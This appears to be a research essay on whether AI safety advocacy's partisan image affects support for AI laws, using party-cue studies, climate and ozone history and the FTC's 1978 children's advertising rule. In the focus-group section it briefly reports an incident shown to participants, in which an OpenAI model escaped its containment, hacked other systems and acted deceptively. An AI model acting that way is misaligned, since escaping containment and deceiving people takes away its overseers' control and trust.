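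Zhang also measured behaviour by offering participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 37% of Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. Hearing about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, including scientists who had endorsed nobody, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. If AI safety works the same way, one organisation's partisan act could make others in the field lose some credibility, including those that had stayed neutral.

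Although they trusted *Nature* less, participants who knew about the endorsement were about as likely as the others to believe a statement, attributed to the journal, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, so a distrusted source might do more harm on AI, where opinions are less settled.

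The endorsement also did two to three times more damage among Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to endorse anyone than among those who were sure it had endorsed someone. A group known for neutrality therefore has more to lose from taking sides than one that people already consider partisan.

Campaigning for a policy seems safer than campaigning for a candidate. Zhang contrasts the *Nature* result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility. An AI safety group that lobbies for a testing law is more like those scientists, while one that spends money to elect Democrats is more like *Nature*. The *Nature* experiment showed the endorsement to people who might otherwise never have heard of it, and measured their trust minutes later.

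Nobody knows how much of the effect would have remained a month later, and most of this research has the same gap. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey* that perhaps hundreds of experiments have found that party cues influence opinion, but that little is known about how long the influence lasts.

### Arguments that still work when a party leader disagrees

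Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) directly tested whether arguing with voters is pointless once they know their party's position, in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They found no support for that idea, although the results so far could suggest it.

According to *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Biden gave their opinions on 5 of 24 policy issues in September 2021. Before each answer they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. Some Republicans, for example, read that Trump had endorsed waterboarding terrorism suspects, along with a paragraph citing a Senate report that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

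With four groups, the researchers could test whether a leader's position makes people ignore an argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument alone raises support by 4 points and the leader's opposition alone lowers it by 6. Among people who see both, support should fall by 6 points if party loyalty makes them ignore the argument, but by only 2 if they weigh the argument and the leader's position separately.

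The results fitted the second pattern. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument worked about as well whether or not people were told that position. This held across the policy issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis and got the same result, which also held in several additional checks.

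This is encouraging for AI safety efforts because it means that Trump's opposition to an AI rule would not stop his voters from responding to arguments for it. They could still end up opposed, because the leader's position often had the larger effect in this study. The study also left out the reasons for a leader's position that voters usually get from conservative or liberal media.

More importantly, Tappin and colleagues varied whether people knew their party leader's position, but not who made the argument. A Republican may accept an argument in an unsigned paragraph but reject it from an activist. So the study shows that arguments can still persuade people who know their leader disagrees, but it can't show that the persuader's own politics are harmless.

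Information about a policy also seems to weaken the influence of party cues. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which it had this effect, while getting people to think harder did not. AI bills are technical and few voters know what is in them, so party cues probably influence opinion more on these bills than on abortion or taxes. Telling people exactly what a bill requires would then reduce that influence more than asking them to set politics aside.

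### Messengers from the audience's own side

A messenger from the audience's own party might win support. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues tried this on climate change in a 2021 paper. For a month, they showed conservative voters in two competitive districts online messages about climate change, with content and messengers meant to fit those voters' values (Scimex, *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*). *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that the researchers surveyed 1,600 people in those districts. Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points. The Journalist's Resource adds that the videos also convinced some Democrats, so a messenger chosen for one party need not put off the other.

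This field experiment studied people in their ordinary lives, so it was more realistic than a survey. But no group saw the same script from a liberal messenger, so the messenger's own effect is unknown. The researchers also cautioned that changing people's beliefs doesn't always lead them to support a policy.

Results from the COVID-19 pandemic are less encouraging about political messengers. *Endorsements vs. information* describes experiments, run with health authorities, on how to persuade people to take precautions. Endorsements from partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarised people.

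Trump may nonetheless have been effective with the right audience. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a trial in which a $100,000 YouTube advertising campaign showed millions of people a 27-second compilation of his favourable remarks about the vaccine. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 in the average county that received the ads, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. If so, each additional vaccination cost only about a dollar. The evidence is weak, however, because chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in ten if the ads had no effect.

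A Republican messenger seems most useful for reaching Republicans, especially on a subject where they expect Republicans to disagree. These studies don't give advocates a strong reason to put a conservative politician in front of every audience. For a mixed audience, an expert with no obvious party may be the safer choice.

### Tests on AI

There appears to be no published experiment in which some respondents were told that an AI proposal came from an EA or AI safety group and others were told that the same proposal came from a different sponsor. The effect of either label on support for a law is therefore unknown, and any estimate has to rely on studies of other topics.

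Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* comes closest to testing the labels, by comparing how much people liked various names for the movement and its causes. Specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness were generally more popular than broad ideas such as EA. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, was consistently less popular than the other terms. Advocates therefore probably lose nothing with the public by calling their work AI safety and leaving the philosophy out. However, these ratings measure how much people like a name, not whether they would oppose a law because of who proposed it.

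In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies published an experiment that varied a politician's party. Almost 6,200 Americans took part. Each considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district and said whether one position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions included making AI companies liable for harms to children and limiting state regulation of AI.

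Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who supported liability, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic ones who did. In *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the institute concluded that pushing for faster AI development was a losing position for Republicans, especially in red states. People are poor at predicting what would change their vote, as the institute warned. The experiment also measured how an AI policy affects support for a politician, whereas the claim about image is about the reverse effect.

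The same survey asked respondents to rate statements about AI by well-known people, with the names removed. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI developers should cultivate moral discernment, 44% with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation. No second group saw the statements with the names attached, so the survey did not measure how much naming each speaker would change agreement.

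Wang (2026) registered another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to finish on November 1, 2026, with 600 to 800 participants. Some participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before dividing $100 among four organisations that address different effects of AI. The study could show whether AI divides people more when they think about culture than when they think about money, but it doesn't vary who is asking for their support.

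### Focus groups on AI risk

The most direct evidence on messengers for AI risk comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen to a script.

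The first script used warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

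These three executives are a poor test of whether conservatives reject AI warnings from liberal messengers, because Musk is a well-known supporter of right-wing causes and all three profit from the technology they were warning about. Conservatives may have distrusted them as businessmen, or may have wanted evidence rather than anyone's opinion. In either case, a conservative spokesman giving the same vague warning might not have done much better.

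Conservatives were more open to particular measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Participants supported the six policies in the first script whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies in the second script included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the US did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

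Focus groups can show why people react as they do, but they can't measure the size of an effect, because they involve few people, not chosen to represent the country, who influence one another. Engagious also didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The second round took place on different dates, and its script also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious called the incident's persuasive effect "sizable", but some of the improvement could have come from these other changes. An experiment that randomly assigned a few thousand people to hear about the executives, the incident or neither would settle this fairly cheaply.

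### What a little-known label could cost

Without an experiment on the label itself, arithmetic can still show how large its effect on public opinion could be. The fall in total support equals the share of people who recognise the label multiplied by the average fall in support among them. If 5% of voters recognise it, and learning of its link to a bill lowers their support by 20 percentage points, total support falls by 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

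| Audience and label | Share who recognise the label | Fall in support among them | Fall in total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters, a little-known movement | 5% | 20 points | 1 point |
| All voters, the same movement with a milder reaction | 5% | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| Republican voters, a Democratic president | 95% | 8 points | 7.6 points |
| Legislators and their staff, the little-known movement | 80% | 20 points | 16 points |

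The assumed 20-point fall is pessimistic. In the climate experiment, Republicans' willingness to email Congress was only 8 points lower when Democrats sponsored the policy, and they were reacting to a party they knew well and opposed. The few Americans who recognise EA mostly like it, so the average effect of its name could be positive. The name's effect on public opinion could therefore hardly explain the defeat of a popular bill. A president's name could reduce support far more, because nearly everyone recognises it.

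Legislators and their staff are different, mainly because more of them know the label. They meet the advocates, read about their donors and hear from lobbyists who want the bill to fail. If 55 members of a 100-seat chamber favoured a bill, a 16-point fall in support would leave 39 and defeat it. Losing one legislator's support could also stop the bill, if that legislator chairs the committee that has to approve it.

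Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four former members of Congress, two from each party, and concluded that politicians face the same partisan pressures as voters but feel them more because their jobs are at stake. Politicians depend on donors and on the committed partisans who vote in primaries. One of the four, the Republican Bob Inglis, had dismissed climate change for six years without looking into the science, because Al Gore cared about it.

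Politicians may also misjudge their own voters. In the 2014 survey, respondents guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic climate policy at −0.82, but Republicans rated it at −0.07, close to neutral. A Republican legislator who made the same mistake about AI could vote against a safety bill to avoid an unlikely backlash.

On the other hand, legislators and their staff often know what a bill would do, and information about a policy weakens the effect of party cues among ordinary people. A staff member who has worked through a bill's reporting rules may care little about who funded the group that suggested them. Almost all of these experiments used members of the public, so it is unclear whether inside knowledge makes legislators more or less sensitive to an advocate's politics.

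## Climate change and the ozone layer

In the 1980s scientists warned governments about two global problems caused by gas emissions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were thinning the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide, mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, was warming the planet. Scientists, environmental lawyers and officials led the early work on both problems, so each cause had the kind of narrow base of support that worries people in AI safety. The US Senate approved the ozone treaty by 83 votes to 0, but climate change became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

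### How the parties moved apart

Egan and Mullin (2023) write in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats showed similar concern about climate change when it first drew political attention. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As late as 2001, most people in both parties blamed human pollution for rising temperatures, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

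| Blame human pollution for warming | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |
| Partisan gap | 20 points | 62 points |

Pew offered more answer choices in 2026 and found a 54-point gap between the parties, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The parties are about as far apart on what to do. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans support more federal climate policy. That gap has never been below 51 points in the decade Pew has asked about it.

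Members of Congress split by party earlier than voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores every member's votes from 0 to 100. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, averaged the scores by party and found a gap of 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. In polls that ran until 2006, voters of the two parties stayed only 10 to 15 points apart on whether the government spent too little on the environment. The spending question doesn't mention climate change, so it may miss an early split on that subject. Still, Republican voters don't seem to have pushed their representatives to the right in the 1990s.

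### Why the gap widened

One explanation is that Republicans came to doubt climate science because Democrats were the ones urging them to believe it. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested this. It used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually back to 1986, and software to track news coverage over the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. An experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that these cues helped cause the scepticism.

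This is the climate change evidence most relevant to the claim about AI safety's image. But Democrats talk most about climate change when they have a bill to pass, which is also when Republicans hear what the bill would cost and its opponents buy advertisements. News coverage alone therefore can't fully separate dislike of the messenger from dislike of the policy.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins tracked public concern every three months during the 2000s. As Skocpol reports, they found that Democratic politicians' warnings raised concern, while Republican votes and arguments against environmental bills lowered it. This finding and Merkley and Stecula's can both be true if Democratic leaders persuaded more people than they put off, but the index of concern wasn't broken down by party, so it can't show whether that happened. In the climate experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, too, a Democratic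 sponsor reduced Republican support but barely changed total support.

The best-known rival explanation is that industry and conservative groups were responsible. Skocpol draws on a study of 141 books, published between 1972 and 2005, that questioned environmental problems. Conservative think tanks sponsored 130 of them or had ties to their authors. The number of books rose sharply after 1990, just as Republicans in Congress moved away from Democrats. Few legislators are likely to have read these books, but their authors also appeared on television and wrote for newspapers.

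Fox News, which many conservatives watch, ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. In February 2007 a major United Nations report on climate science came out and Al Gore's film about global warming won an Academy Award. Fox began to present climate science as a hoax that month, and one commentator called it "a kind of religion of the left". Republican scepticism then rose steeply, although Fox may have been partly following its audience.

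Merkley and Stecula think this explanation is overrated. They argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public. Climate deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles about climate change between 1984 and 2014. George Marshall, a lifelong environmentalist who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that a quarter is a great deal of attention, and that a confident performer with a good story will beat a cautious scientist. But he reluctantly agreed that his own side had narrowed its appeal. It had presented climate change as a story about ecological collapse, social justice and self-denial, which pleased its supporters and funders, and had shown little interest in anyone else's concerns.

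Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, provides evidence against the idea that conservatives simply distrust science. How closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it didn't predict their doubts about evolution. They seem to have learned their doubts about climate change from political debate, though Tesler's result doesn't show whether they did so by reacting against Gore or by listening to Republicans.

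The cost of cutting emissions also matters. Egan and Mullin point out that Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on carbon-intensive industries, and that cutting emissions requires taxes and regulation, which have long divided Americans. Democrats worried about cost too. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Republican states have still built clean energy where it is profitable. Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas had 38% of the country's clean-power capacity at the end of 2021.

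The timing suggests that the first cause was cost, which gave carbon industries a reason to fight climate policy. Those industries and their conservative allies then helped turn Republican legislators against it in the 1990s, and Republican voters followed in the 2000s. If that is right, the advocates' image mattered mainly in the shift among voters, when opponents could point to Gore.

### The cap-and-trade bill of 2009 and 2010

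The backers of the biggest attempt to pass a national climate law tried hard to avoid looking left-wing. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups. Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated over how fast to cut emissions and which industries would get free permits. They chose cap-and-trade because it worked through markets and had a Republican history. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund, under Fred Krupp, had joined a power-company executive, Jim Rogers, and the Bush White House in backing a trading scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain. The scheme passed easily and cut emissions at a lower cost than expected.

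Krupp and Rogers were both in USCAP and hoped to repeat this success. Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote against any limit on carbon, so USCAP needed Republican votes and expected its corporate members to win them. Skocpol describes the bargain as lopsided. A company could shape the bill inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups couldn't campaign for a stronger bill without breaking the deal, so they kept making concessions.

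On June 26, 2009, the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It was the first comprehensive climate bill to pass either chamber, according to *Learning from past climate policy failures*. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, and it would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans.

That summer the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted the bill's supporters at public meetings. Opponents renamed the scheme "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. Few voters could judge this claim for themselves, since only 24% had said in a Rasmussen poll in May that they understood what cap-and-trade meant. The bill's supporters spent about $50 million on advertisements that promised jobs, security and less pollution but hardly explained the bill.

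The Senate required 60 votes to end debate, and the bill's backers never came close. John McCain, the Republican who had co-sponsored climate bills in 2003 and 2005, faced a primary challenge from a right-wing radio host and dropped the cause. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. That September, Mike Castle, a Republican congressman who had supported cap-and-trade, lost his Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate.

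A better image would have had to change many senators' votes. Democrats and their allies held at most 60 seats. In 2003, ten Democrats had voted against McCain's bill and six Republicans had voted for it. If the same numbers had crossed party lines in 2010, the bill would have had about 56 votes. Even with as many Republican votes as McCain had won, USCAP would still have needed to persuade several Democrats, who objected to the bill because of coal and oil jobs in their states.

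### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, examined the failure in a report commissioned by the Rockefeller Family Fund. She concluded that USCAP had relied on private bargaining among powerful people when it needed organised public pressure. In her view, it had also failed to notice how far the Republican Party had moved, though the evidence was in environmentalists' own scorecards.

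Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for Barack Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, had spent $47 million over two years building a network across the states. In January 2010 Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the health bill nearly failed. The coalition's local groups pressed Democrats to pass it, even though it no longer included the public insurance plan they wanted. Climate campaigners had more money but no such network, and their left wing disliked the compromise with polluters.

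This comparison doesn't prove that better organising would have saved the climate bill. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades, and it offered families insurance, while the climate bill would have raised their energy prices. Skocpol partly accepted this. Replying to critics in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she proposed returning 75 to 80% of carbon tax revenue to citizens in annual cheques. She called environmentalism a cause of the educated upper-middle class, and recalled an advocate at Harvard who thought an extra $25 a month for electricity was hardly anything.

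Other critics thought the campaign had come closer to success than Skocpol allowed. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, insisted that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Skocpol answered that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule that procedure out for climate legislation. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that USCAP's plan was sound but poorly executed.

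In *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, published in Grist, the journalist David Roberts agreed with most of Skocpol's account. He wrote that campaigners had mistaken broad, shallow support in polls for a constituency that would turn up at town halls. But he thought the bill would have passed without the recession or the 60-vote rule, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy. Columbia Journalism Review reported that he doubted a broader coalition could succeed unless Congress changed its rules.

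Skocpol criticized USCAP for being elite, not for being ideologically narrow. Its members included large corporations, and it courted Republicans. She wanted it to reach lower-income people through unions, churches and community groups, and she expected almost nothing from Republicans. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) also concluded from her report that uniting Democrats was the key. An AI safety movement that followed her advice would probably have more members and look more left-wing.

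Democrats passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. According to Egan and Mullin, its advocates concentrated on winning over every Democrat, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, and it passed on party-line votes. They had also switched from charging for carbon to subsidising clean energy, which is easier to win support for. But Trump's second administration quickly reversed Biden-era climate policies, Insurance Journal reports.

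### How the ozone treaty won Republican support

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers opposed further limits, and the early Reagan administration showed little interest in imposing any. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that later joined USCAP, sued the government in 1984 to force it to regulate CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by roughly 40% each spring.

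In 1986 DuPont, the largest of the manufacturers, and the industry's lobbying group switched from opposing international limits to supporting them. They now expected new American rules in any case, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont also had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes.

Some of Reagan's officials still objected. The press reported in 1987 that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, and he was widely ridiculed. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a strong treaty, and the president's economic advisers found that its benefits would far exceed its costs. Reagan sided with them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and the Senate approved it in March 1988. Ten days later,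 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### What made the difference

The clearest difference between the ozone treaty and climate policy is cost. Coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's price, and the US government estimated that the treaty would cost tens of billions of dollars in total over many decades and bring trillions in benefits. Carbon dioxide came from nearly every power station, car and factory, and in 2009 the alternatives were still expensive. Cost also helps explain the companies' behaviour, since the few chemical firms that made CFCs could sell the replacements, while coal companies had no other product.

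Visible harm probably mattered less to the ozone agreement than people remember. Satellite images of the ozone hole were frightening, and most Americans knew about skin cancer, for which Reagan himself had been treated. But scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, so the negotiators in Montreal did not take it into account. Brulle and colleagues found that severe weather had no significant effect on public concern about climate change.

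The ozone treaty also had the backing of a Republican president, at a time when the parties in Congress were much closer on the environment. In 2022, Biden backed two measures meant to slow climate change, and the votes on them help to separate the influence of the president's party from that of cost and industry. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in August, but in September 21 Republican senators voted for the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

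| Measure | President | Industry's position | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Reagan (R) | Main producers in favour | 83–0 |
| Acid rain trading, 1990 | Bush (R) | Some power companies in favour | Passed by a wide margin |
| Cap-and-trade, 2010 | Obama (D) | Divided, with most fossil fuel companies opposed | No vote |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Biden (D) | Divided | 51–50 on party lines |
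| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | Biden (D) | Manufacturers in favour | 69–27 |

Some Republicans supported the Kigali Amendment in 2022, even though it dealt with climate change and a Democratic president backed it. But American manufacturers expected to gain from it and hardly any voters had heard of it, advantages that few AI bills would share. It therefore doesn't show that a well-known bill with a Democratic sponsor could also win Republican support.

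The ozone rules also survived partisan attacks. In 1992 Bush mocked Gore as "Ozone Man", and in 1995 some House Republicans tried to repeal or delay the ban on CFCs. They failed, and by then companies had invested in substitutes. A law may be safest from a change of government once the companies it regulates would lose money if it were repealed.

These cases count against the strongest form of the claim that a movement's image determines its political support. The ozone campaign succeeded with a base of scientists and environmental lawyers, while USCAP failed despite its corporate partners and market-friendly plan. Krupp and Rogers won in 1990 and lost twenty years later with much the same approach, so their image can't explain much of the difference. By then the Republican Party had changed, and the later bill would have cost far more.

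There could still be a smaller effect. Merkley and Stecula give good reason to think that prominent Democrats made Republican voters more sceptical about climate change, and those voters later punished legislators who compromised. But ozone and climate change differed in cost, industry support and sponsorship, and each difference favoured action on ozone, so nobody can work out from the two cases how many votes climate advocates lost because of who they were.

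## The Federal Trade Commission's children's advertising rule, 1978 to 1981

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed to restrict television advertising to children. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Yet Democrats led much of the attack on the agency, and it lost most of its support in Congress within about two years, whereas climate change took decades to divide the parties. By the end of May 1980 Congress had let the agency's funding lapse and had taken away much of the legal power behind the proposal.

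### What the FTC proposed

The FTC published its formal notice on April 27, 1978. J. Howard Beales, who later ran the agency's consumer protection work, sets out its three main restrictions in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (2004):

- a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand what advertisements are for, which at first meant those under eight
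- a ban on advertising the sugary foods most harmful to teeth to audiences with many children aged eight to eleven
- a requirement that companies advertising other sugary foods to those older children also pay for health or nutrition messages

Three advocacy groups had petitioned for such a rule: Consumers Union, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, and Action for Children's Television. The head of the Food and Drug Administration also urged the FTC to act, because of the risk to children's teeth.

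Tracy Westen, who ran the rulemaking, describes the evidence in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). Children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products. Psychologists reported that children aged three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television. The average 18-year-old had fourteen decayed teeth. The evidence that young children misunderstood advertisements was strong, but showing how much tooth decay the advertisements caused was much harder, because sugary food is only one cause of decay.

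The law lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Congress had confirmed in the mid-1970s that it could write rules for whole industries. Westen's team argued that an advertisement deceives a child who doesn't know it is an advertisement. But according to Mnookin and Foote (1980), the proposal relied mainly on unfairness, a standard with few precedents. That made it easier for opponents to portray the FTC as inventing its own powers.

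Pertschuk had expected the proposal to be fairly safe politically. He knew that broadcasters were powerful, but as he recalled in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), he thought few legislators would side with "junk food" advertisers against children. He presented the rule as a conservative measure, an extension of old laws against exploiting minors.

### How the agency lost

The first serious blow to the proposal came from the Washington Post, which usually supported an active FTC. On March 1, 1978, eight weeks before the formal notice, the newspaper wrote that the proposal would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". An advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk with delight that the attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy".

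TechFreedom's *Thanks FTC, But We Don't Need a National Nanny* reprints the Post's editorial, which agreed that children ate too much sugar. The Post was open to warning labels, limits on sugar in food and compulsory dental health messages on television. It objected to an advertising ban because it did not think the government should protect children from their parents' failure to say no. A general dislike of regulation can't explain this position, because limits on sugar would have interfered with food companies at least as much as limits on their advertising.

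Industry then organised on a scale the agency had never faced. Opponents raised $16 million, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's annual budget, and 32 companies and associations lobbied together. The opponents included broadcasters, makers of cereal, sugar, sweets and toys, and farmers who grew wheat for cereal. Cigarette companies did not advertise to children but joined because they expected to be next. Westen later thought the FTC should have proposed one remedy at a time, because putting them all in one document united every possible opponent.

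Kellogg and groups representing advertisers, advertising agencies and toy makers also went to court. Pertschuk had said in speeches that children's advertising was "inherently unfair", and he would have to decide whether it was. In November 1978 the trial judge, Gesell (1978), disqualified him for bias. An appeals court reversed the ruling in December 1979, but Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair.

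Pertschuk had also neglected Congress. His staff expected Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat, to support them at a budget hearing in March 1979. Early instead asked what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, in his district, and walked out. The staff went through three days of the Worcester newspaper and found fifteen advertisements showing benefits from FTC actions, such as discounts on Levi's jeans. Pertschuk sent Early the list and courted him for months, and a year later Early praised the agency. Few other members changed their minds in time, and many had already promised their votes to business lobbyists.

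By late 1979 funeral directors, insurers, used-car dealers and others were asking Congress for relief from FTC actions. They focused on the bill that authorised the agency's work, which *The FTC in the 1980's* calls the agency's Achilles' heel. Voteview records the House's first vote on that bill (*96th Congress > House > Vote 606*, 1979) and the votes that followed.

| Date | Decision | Yes–No | Voteview entry |
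|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 27, 1979 | House passes its bill, which would let Congress veto FTC rules | 321–63 | House vote 606 |
| Feb. 6, 1980 | Senate rejects an amendment for congressional review of the FTC | 44–53 | Senate vote 543 |
| Feb. 28, 1980 | House tells its negotiators to insist on review of FTC rules | 257–115 | House vote 768 |
| Mar. 26, 1980 | House agrees to fund the FTC until April 30, but not to issue new rules | 216–201 | House vote 815 |
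| May 1, 1980 | House restores funding until May 31 | 284–96 | House vote 863 |
| May 1, 1980 | Senate does the same | 71–10 | Senate vote of May 1 |
| May 21, 1980 | Senate approves the final compromise | 74–15 | Senate vote 660 |

The House bill targeted the FTC's funeral rule but not its children's advertising proposal. The Senate committee's bill did target that proposal, and an amendment to save it failed in February. Wendell Ford, the Kentucky Democrat who led the Senate's negotiators, wanted to combine both chambers' favours to industry so that all the businesses that gained would help him override a veto.

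The FTC's defenders had begun to recover by then. Unions, consumer groups and older people's organisations formed a coalition in the autumn of 1979. Nearly a hundred newspapers criticised Congress, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed legislators championing one industry after another. President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. On April 24, 1980, he told the negotiators exactly what he would refuse to sign, and the senators conceded several points.

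Funding still lapsed at the end of April, and the FTC briefly shut down. Newspapers showed its lawyers packing case files into boxes. Beales calls it almost unprecedented for Congress to close a single agency over a policy dispute.

Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act on May 28, 1980. The act barred the FTC from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness and suspended its power to write any advertising rule on that basis until late 1982. It also let the two chambers of Congress, acting together, veto any new FTC rule, a power the courts later struck down. In his *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*, Carter called the veto unconstitutional but said he was signing because "the very existence of this agency is at stake".

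The FTC could still have written a children's rule based on deception. On March 31, 1981, its staff reported that children of six and under could not understand the purpose of advertising, but recommended dropping the rule because they could find no workable remedy. Children that young made up about half the audience of only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. To cover Saturday morning television, the FTC would have had to ban advertisements wherever they made up about 19% of the audience, which would have affected many more older viewers. The staff also struggled to define the harmful foods, since potato chips and dried fruit turned out to be among the worst for teeth.

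By then Ronald Reagan was president, and the chairman he appointed opposed the rule. The FTC published its decision to end the proceeding on October 2, 1981. Westen says the reasons were mainly political, although he accepts that the practical problems were real. The ban on using unfairness as grounds for such a rule has lasted. Food Safety News (2011) quoted the FTC telling food companies that the law still forbade it to issue a rule restricting food advertising to children.

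### Democrats on both sides

The Voteview entries don't give party breakdowns, but many Democrats must have voted against the FTC's wishes. The totals for another bill in 1980, listed in the Social Security Administration's *Vote Tallies*, imply that the House had about 158 Republicans. Even if all of them voted for the House's FTC bill in November 1979, roughly 160 Democrats, more than half of all House Democrats, must have voted for it too.

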